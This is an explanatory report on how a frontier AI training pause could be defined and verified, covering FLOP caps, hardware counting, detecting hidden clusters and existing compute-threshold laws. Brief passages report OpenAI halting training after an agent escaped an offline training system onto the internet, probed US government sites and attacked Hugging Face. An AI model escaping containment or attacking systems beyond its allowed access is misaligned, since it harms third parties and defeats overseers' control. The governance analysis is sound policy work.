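# How to define what a frontier AI training pause forbids, and what each definition makes outsiders measure

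## What a training pause has to specify

A training pause is a commitment, law or treaty under which an AI developer stops a defined set of training activities, usually for a limited time. Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the level of today's most advanced ones. Rivals will only keep to a pause if each can be fairly sure the others have stopped too, so a verifier outside the company has to confirm that it has stopped. The verifier may be an auditor, regulator, competitor or another government.

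*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, argues that without clear rules, verification has no benchmark and nobody can know what counts as a violation. Such rules are hard to write because "training" covers several different activities and no instrument measures whether a model is "frontier".

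### Calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 2023. It asked all AI labs for a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the OpenAI model released eight days earlier.

The pause could not have been verified as written. "More powerful" might mean trained with more computation, built with more parameters, or better at exams, and a model can be better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at translation. Test scores also come too late, because a model has to be trained before it can be tested, and the signatories wanted to prevent the training. Computation would have been the easiest reading to check, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so outsiders had no number to compare with. The signatories did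 not define the pause by computation, even though they quoted and agreed with an earlier OpenAI statement about limiting "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

The vocabulary had changed by July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, if that ever becomes necessary. They left open when the tools should be used. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that at some point the acceleration of frontier development "may be so high" that the world will need to pace it. That wording doesn't specify how high.

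*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published a week after the statement, defines pacing roughly as deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of capability. A pause is the strictest form of pacing. The paper lists four ways for the government to pace development. It could stop all improvement of frontier models for a while. It could require each company to reserve minimum shares of its computing power for outside customers and for openly published safety work. It could bar companies from using their newest models to automate AI research, or it could cap the risk that independent assessors estimate. A verifier's work would depend on the option, ranging from reading computing logs to judging arguments about catastrophe.

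Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined the call on 12 September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026; date from ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now wanted a slowdown, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but his outline gives no unit for that rate.

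### What OpenAI stopped in September 2026

Two weeks later, OpenAI halted training of its "latest" models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed.

The scope of OpenAI's pause was wider and vaguer than the headlines suggested. The immediate cause came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got onto the live internet from a system meant to be offline. OpenAI stopped that run. Later, according to its incident report as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it extended the stop to the rest of the "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" that involved its "most capable" models.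 Inference means running a trained model, so the pause covered much more than training. The wording did not cover running the same models without tools.

Neither Condon's report nor the passage IANS quoted names the models covered or gives a figure for computation, so "most capable" might mean two models or ten. It is also unclear whether "defined broadly" applies to tool use alone or to the whole list. OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and then carrying out further adversarial testing. The company itself would judge when it had met that condition.

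OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning, one kind of training, and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* dates the resumption to 1 October, which would make the wider pause at most eleven days long. Neither development involved pretraining, the stage that usually takes the most computation. OpenAI may have stopped pretraining and restarted it without comment, or it may never have stopped; the announcements are consistent with both.

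An earlier halt shows that a company can be more specific. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, with the largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also notes. These details tell a verifier which stage of training stopped, what the models were for and roughly what scale of training was affected, but they don't include a figure for size.

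### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish.

Pretraining fixes that. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters to make the error slightly smaller. This process repeats over trillions of tokens, on thousands of linked chips, for weeks or months. Along the way, engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Because a checkpoint is a file, training can continue from it the next morning or a year later in another building, so people can disagree about where one training run ends and the next begins.

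Post-training turns the pretrained model into a product. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. During inference, which follows post-training, people use the model and its parameters stay fixed.

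The stages are easier to define separately than to tell apart in a data centre. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, since the model must generate attempts before anyone can grade them, and the same chips can do both training and inference. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* considers meters that outsiders could fit to existing hardware to record energy use and traffic between chips. These meters could not show what the chips were computing, so a pause that forbids training but permits inference also needs evidence from other sources, such as logs or inspectors.

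### Counting the computation

The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those parameters.

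By the formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Training a model twice as large on half as many tokens takes the same amount, so a verifier cannot work out how much computation went into a model from its size alone.

FLOP, an amount of computation, is easily confused with FLOP/s, a speed. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can do nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 17 days, and 1,000 would take about six months. A limit on FLOP restricts the total computation in a training run, whereas a developer under a limit on FLOP/s could still complete a large run by using slower hardware for longer.

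The main reason to count computation is that more of it has consistently produced better models. Researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found in 2020 that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase parameters, data and computation together. A larger model can store more patterns and more text gives it more to learn from, but both require more computation. Developers acted on this. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, doubling about every five and a half months. However, lower prediction error is only loosely linked to the ability to do any particular dangerous thing, and better methods keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Computation is a proxy for what people worry about, chosen largely because it can be counted.

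### Five choices in every definition

Any definition of a pause has to specify what the verifier measures, over what unit, at what level, with what exceptions and from what date. None of the three pauses described so far specifies all five.

| | 2023 open letter | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | "Power", undefined | Type of training (reinforcement learning) | Type of activity (training, evaluation, inference with tools) |
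| Unit | AI system | Models meant for deployment, plus one large planned run | Model |
| Level | GPT-4 | No figure | "Most capable", no names or figure |
| Exceptions | Systems no more powerful than GPT-4 | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Inference without tools |
| Dates | At once, for at least six months | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | No stated start; ends when fixes pass testing |

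The choice of measure determines when outsiders can detect a violation. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a training run in advance, so a verifier can object before it starts. To check a rule about dangerous capabilities, a verifier has to test a model that is already at least partly trained. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a rule about computation for this reason, and because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. However, a rule about computation will sometimes forbid harmless models and permit harmful ones.

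A pause that limits training computation has to specify whether the limit applies to each run, each model or the whole company, as well as how large it is. Suppose the limit is 100 units and a developer trains a model in three runs of 60, each continuing from the last checkpoint. The developer complies if the limit applies to each run, but not if it applies to the model, which has used 180 units in total. To check a per-run limit, the verifier needs an agreed way to tell runs apart. A per-model limit requires a reliable history of every checkpoint, and a company-wide limit requires an account of all the company's computing.

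Setting the level means deciding where existing models fall relative to it. A level just above the best current model stops the frontier from advancing but lets everyone else catch up, while a higher one permits another generation of models. Numerical proposals differ widely, and any fixed number becomes outdated as methods improve, so somebody also needs the authority to revise it.

Most disputes are likely to be about exceptions. Exempting small runs only requires measuring their size, but exempting safety research requires someone to judge an experiment's purpose, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. OpenAI's August halt raised a mild version of this problem. Help Net Security reports that the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into newly secured systems, which requires someone to decide which work qualifies.

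A pause that takes effect on a given date has to cover runs already under way and checkpoints already saved. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident and planned a fresh run in its place. A pause that forbids new runs but lets old ones finish would allow OpenAI to finish training the abandoned model but not to train its replacement. If the pause is defined by computation, the date also determines whether a developer's count starts at zero or includes computation already used.

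### Two assurances

Once the limit is defined, a verifier needs assurance both that everything the developer has declared is within it and that the developer has left nothing out. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction between the correctness and the completeness of a country's declaration.

To check that a developer has declared a run correctly, the verifier compares the claimed parameters, tokens and chip-hours with one another and with logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that outsiders can verify, now or in the near future, how much computing is done and how it is divided between training and inference. It does not think that developers' own reports can replace outside checks.

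Completeness is harder to verify, because even perfect records of declared runs don't cover undeclared ones. The verifier has to start from the hardware and establish how many advanced chips exist, who has them, and whether the declared work accounts for their computing time. The Board says it helps that large clusters are physically conspicuous and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also describes a scheme in which developers would notify an authority before a large run, and firms renting out computing would check for that notice before granting access. But a developer can rent capacity in a country outside the scheme, and chips can be smuggled.

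The definition determines how thorough this search must be. At the speeds used above, 1,000 H100s running for a year perform a little over 10²⁵ FLOP. If the limit on a run is 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier who overlooks that many chips for a year could miss a violation. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, the verifier would have to overlook about 80,000 chips for a year to miss one.

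## Limits on the computation used in one training run

A per-run cap forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Runs below the cap stay legal, and so does using existing models.

The cap limits the size of each run, not the total amount of training. A company with 100,000 H100 chips, working at 40% of their top speed, performs about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could finish three runs of the maximum size every day. It could also chain those runs together into one large model, unless the rule counts their combined computation.

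### Counting the FLOP in a run

The rule needs a definition of a run, and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains a broad one. MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. Its treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't escape the cap by calling a run something else.

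*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two ways to measure how much computation a training run uses. A verifier can start from the model's design or from the hardware.

The calculation from the model uses the formula C = 6ND. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

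6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This agrees with the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for the same model and is more than three times the 10²⁴ they would allow. DeepSeek-V3 has far more than 37 billion parameters in total, and using that total in the formula would give a figure many times too high.

The hardware-based calculation multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and their utilization, the fraction of top speed they reached. Utilization is always well below 100%, because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from one another. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take roughly 2.3 million H100-hours.

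Chip-hours are easy to log, but utilization is harder to establish. A verifier who assumes 40% when the developer achieved 50% will undercount the run by a fifth. The formula needs no utilization figure, but it relies on the developer to report parameters and tokens honestly. It also fits some model designs better than others. Chips also do work that the formula ignores, such as repeating calculations to save memory or redoing a stretch of training after a fault. For a run close to the limit, the rule has to specify whether that work counts.

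Reinforcement learning complicates the count further, because the model produces its attempts at tasks through inference. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to parameter changes, except what the rule specifically excludes. The attempts would presumably count under that approach, since the parameter changes depend on them. A rule that left them out would miss a share of training computation that has grown as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

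### Why the number format matters

Numbers stored in fewer bits are less precise but quicker to process. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format (FP8) as in a 16-bit one (FP16), and much of a training run can be done at the lower precision. If a treaty converted all operations to FP16 by bit length, each FP8 operation would count as half an operation, so a developer who switched from FP16 to FP8 could halve a run's official size while doing the same number of operations.

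Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. When they rate chips, they multiply speed by bit length, which makes one 8-bit operation worth half a 16-bit one. On that conversion, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FP8 operations is equivalent to 0.75 × 10²⁴ in FP16, but it still breaks a 10²⁴ cap because the actual count is above the cap. A run of 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations in a 32-bit format also breaks it, since the FP16 equivalent is 1.4 × 10²⁴.

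The number format also affects how fast a given set of chips can reach the cap. The draft treaty assumes FP8 at 50% utilization, at which sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. In FP16 at 40% utilization, they would take about five years. Any estimate of what a hidden cluster could do is just as uncertain.

### The proposed levels

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four would prohibit training above a specific amount of computation, and the highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest.

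Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, the Strict Threshold, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A run at the Strict Threshold cost around a million dollars at 2025 prices. Several models that were somewhat behind the frontier exceeded this limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

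MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives fuller reasons for the limit. The main one is that nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model. Researchers can't reliably infer a model's abilities from its predicted error, and the predictions assume that methods and data stay the same. Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues that the limit should be well below anything that already looks worrying. It also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and by then better methods would produce more capable models with 10²⁴ FLOP.

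MIRI acknowledges that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a bet that nobody can build superintelligence with that much computation and the methods available when the agreement starts. The draft treaty also restricts research into better methods, because otherwise the bet would get riskier every year.

A limit below the current frontier has precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Their own draft treaty, by contrast, would let people keep using all of the 50 to 100 models that, by their count, had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. This is partly because developers have released many of those models openly and nobody can recall the copies. The treaty's technical body could also authorize exceptions, even above the Strict Threshold, for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

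An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), whose authors include Andrea Miotti, recommended starting at the same figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, because the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Only a single multinational research consortium could work above the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and colleagues (2025), as prohibiting training above 10²⁷ FLOP and requiring licences from 10²⁵.

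Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also chose 10²⁷, which was more than any developer had used for a model when he wrote. His cap covers all the computation behind a model's output, so it is broader than a limit on one run. He calls computation a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but one that outsiders can measure and verify. He wants the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and he relies on legal liability and licensing for dangerous systems below it. He accepts that a computation limit probably won't stop human-level general AI unless the limit is quite low.

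The 10²⁵ figure has the weakest backing. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it, without arguing for it, as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap and Barten instead list it as the point at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training, although Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Approval, licence or monitoring above | Would a new run the size of DeepSeek-V3's be legal? |
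|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10²⁴ FLOP | A lower threshold, with review by a regulator | No, except in the multinational consortium |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | None listed | Yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
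| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, for reporting | Yes |

Much of the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ comes from the caps' different purposes. Scher and colleagues want their cap, along with the research restrictions, to keep dangerous models from ever being built. Aguirre relies on other rules to catch most of them, so a government that adopted his cap without his liability and licensing rules would get much less protection than he intended.

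A high cap also delays the start of the pause. If training computation keeps doubling every five and a half months, a cap at ten times the largest existing run would constrain nobody for about 18 months. Scher and colleagues' cap, by contrast, would stop work at the frontier on the day it took effect.

Erben and colleagues recommend using computation thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention, and advise against using them to track a particular level of capability over time. Regulators can correct a mistake in such a list far more easily than a mistake in a prohibition.

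### Checking declared runs

Under the draft treaty, the developer's government would report a monitored run in advance and provide the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. They could then monitor the run and ask for checkpoints.

The inspectors' basic check is to compare the two ways of counting, which Erben and colleagues include among their methods for verifying a declared amount. Suppose a developer declares a run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the logs show 4.6 million H100-hours, twice what that run should need at 40% utilization. Either the chips ran at 20% utilization, which engineers should be able to explain, or they spent half their time on something else. Companies that rent out computing may be able to confirm how much a customer used,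 without seeing the model or its data.

Agreement between two sets of records is weak evidence if the developer wrote both. For independent accounting of a model's total FLOP, MIRI cites *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten list the paper's methods, which include measuring power use and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerunning declared work. In a rerun, inspectors could start from a saved checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. They would need to repeat only a small sample, and a developer who had invented the record would have trouble producing checkpoints that match.

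Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a proposal to measure training computation with a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor would record the computation behind every intermediate result and pass on a digital receipt with that result. Adding up the receipts from the random starting parameters to the finished model would give the total. The hardware is not ready to deploy and would need several years of research.

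Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of declared sites to keep working however low the cap is, because inspectors watch each chip individually. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut. A low cap costs more to enforce because it covers many more developers. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments have agreed to let the inspectors in and that only specialized AI chips matter, and they leave ordinary computers out of their analysis.

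### Looking for undeclared runs

Inspectors can only watch the chips they know about. New chips are easier to track than those people already own, because a handful of companies make them and inspectors could follow each one from the factory. The research group Epoch AI has catalogued facilities housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Starting from these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

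Outsiders can recognise a large facility by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip) draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. That takes rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd next to a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits entirely inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents.

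Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The evidence for the exact figure is thin because it comes from one open analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Outsiders might find smaller sites with more effort, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. Scher and colleagues reach a similar view by their own reasoning. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, sites with 1,000 are an unclear case, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

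The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a cluster. An owner who disguises the cooling or generates power on site might conceal a larger cluster, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Human sources matter more in that case because staff can report a secret project, though smaller sites employ fewer people who might do so. Both Scher and colleagues and Erben and colleagues want protection for whistleblowers.

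### How low a cap outsiders can police

In a summary of their paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a developer can use fewer chips for longer, so whether a pause is enforceable also depends on how long a secret project could continue.

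In FP16 at 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 3.4 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. The same arithmetic gives the size of cluster that a verifier has to be able to find for each cap, if a secret run lasts 100 days:

| Cap | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 290 | About 3 days |
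| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 2,900 | About 29 days |
| 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 100 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 290,000 | About 8 years |

A verifier enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to find clusters of about 300 chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten think clusters are mostly detectable at around 10,000 chips. The clusters needed to reach 10²⁵ are still below that size. The lowest cap that outsiders could enforce mainly by looking for large facilities is around 3 × 10²⁵. Even that may be optimistic, because 10,000 chips using FP8 at 50% utilization would reach about 8.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days and 3 × 10²⁶ in a year.

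Only the 10²⁷ proposals are clearly above that range, and a determined state could still reach 10²⁷ in secret. A concealed cluster of 100,000 H100s, using FP8 at 50% utilization, could do so in about four months. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a facility that large would be difficult but not impossible. Falling training costs make these limits harder to enforce over time.

MIRI knew that a low cap is harder to monitor but chose to give the problem little weight. It notes that 100,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁴. To help detect smaller runs, the draft treaty also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. MIRI concedes that outsiders probably can't reliably monitor clusters that small either.

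Even so, the cap that is easiest to police may not be the safest. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and one country secretly runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days in FP16. It can train a model with 34 times as much computation as its compliant rivals may use, and the prospect of this could keep those rivals from signing. But the secret run would use only about a thirtieth of the computation that a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would openly allow every developer.

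## Compute and cost thresholds already written into law

The US government, the European Union, California and New York have all used training computation to decide which AI developers a law should cover. None of them has forbidden a training run for being too large. A developer that exceeds the threshold has to publish, report or test something, and can then continue training. The wording around these thresholds suits a much more lenient rule than a pause, though anyone drafting a pause will be tempted to borrow the numbers.

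### The five texts

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report how they protected their most powerful models and how those models performed in safety tests. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

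The order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with an internal network faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. About 100,000 H100s working in a 16-bit format would reach that peak. At 40% utilization, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in 29 days.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the policy database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. His June 2026 order instead calls for classified benchmarking to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service. It also rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

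The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer must then notify the Commission and take on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks. The Commission can apply the same classification to a model trained with less computation, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it shouldn't be classified this way. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

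California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) had the most elaborate threshold. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group on alternatives (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

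*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It keeps the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but has no cost test. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about the model on release and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

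New York's RAISE Act initially resembled SB 1047, but amendments brought it close to SB 53. As passed by legislators, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these, meaning smaller models trained on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (New York State Senate, 2026), which replaces the cost tests with California's revenue test and removes the distillation provision.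 The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened registration in November 2026.

| | Threshold | Does later training count? | Who counts | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Not specified | Developer | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, the total is cumulative | Developer, which notifies the Commission | European Commission, by delegated act |
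| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Under a separate limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | Developer | A state agency, for operations only |
| SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Yes | Not specified, so in practice the developer | Legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Not specified, so in practice the developer | Legislature, on yearly advice from a state office |

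A draft bill in the US House of Representatives could suspend enforcement of both state laws. It would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

### What outsiders learn about the count

Neither state law requires a developer to disclose how much computation it used. The report SB 53 requires when a developer releases a model includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. New York's registration form covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, although the state office can ask for more. The EU, by contrast, requires developers to document the computation used in training and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

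People outside the companies disagree about whom the American laws cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the 10²⁶ threshold several orders of magnitude above current models, which would mean that SB 53 covers nobody. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register under the same threshold. Brookings is probably wrong, since 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁶ in a month, but no official figure settles the matter. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the New York law nor the state's announcement names any company or product.

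Under Order 14110, since revoked, and SB 1047, which was vetoed, a regulator could have checked developers' declarations against records from the owners and operators of computing clusters. The order required owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer meant to train one, and keep records for seven years. The three remaining laws have no equivalent, so regulators have almost no way to test whether developers' declarations are complete.

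### Why legislators added a dollar figure

As computation gets cheaper, a law whose only threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP will eventually cover start-ups and universities as well as the few giant companies it was aimed at. A cost test keeps the smaller developers out. SB 1047 set its cost threshold at $100 million, which would have risen only with inflation. SB 53 uses a revenue test for the same purpose, and its stated aim is to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

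SB 1047 defines the cost of training as the price of the computation at "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", whatever the developer actually paid. This makes sense because a company that owns its chips has no rental bill, and its accounts would show construction, electricity and depreciation spread over many projects. But a verifier then needs the number of chip-hours and a fair rental price for that type of chip when training began. Prices vary with the length of the contract, and some companies train on chips of their own design that they may not rent out.

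The first version of the RAISE Act counted only the "final training run". A verifier would have had to separate that run from the experiments and failed attempts before it, and developers would have had a reason to classify part of the final run as earlier work.

Cost is easier to check than FLOP in one respect, because multiplying chip-hours by price requires no estimate of utilization. But a model can meet one threshold and not the other. In a 16-bit format at 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million, and SB 1047 would have covered it. In an 8-bit format at 50% utilization, the same number of operations takes about 28 million hours and costs $56 million, so the bill would not have applied.

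The bigger problem for a pause is that a dollar limit permits more computation as prices fall. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20 cents an hour, it would buy about 7 × 10²⁶. Legislators wanted a test that would spare small companies as computing got cheaper, but a pause with the same test would permit larger training runs every year. The agency in charge of SB 1047's threshold couldn't have corrected this, because it could change the number of operations but not the $100 million.

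A revenue test is easier to check than either, at least for companies that publish audited accounts, but revenue has almost nothing to do with training. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train the largest model in the world and stay below $500 million in revenue. Such a company is exempt from some of SB 53's paperwork, but a pause with the same test would let it go on training while its competitors stopped.

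### Using the same numbers to forbid training

California may soon move beyond reporting requirements. In November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed emergency shutdown powers, baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A state must be much surer of its definitions to prohibit an activity than to require a report on it.

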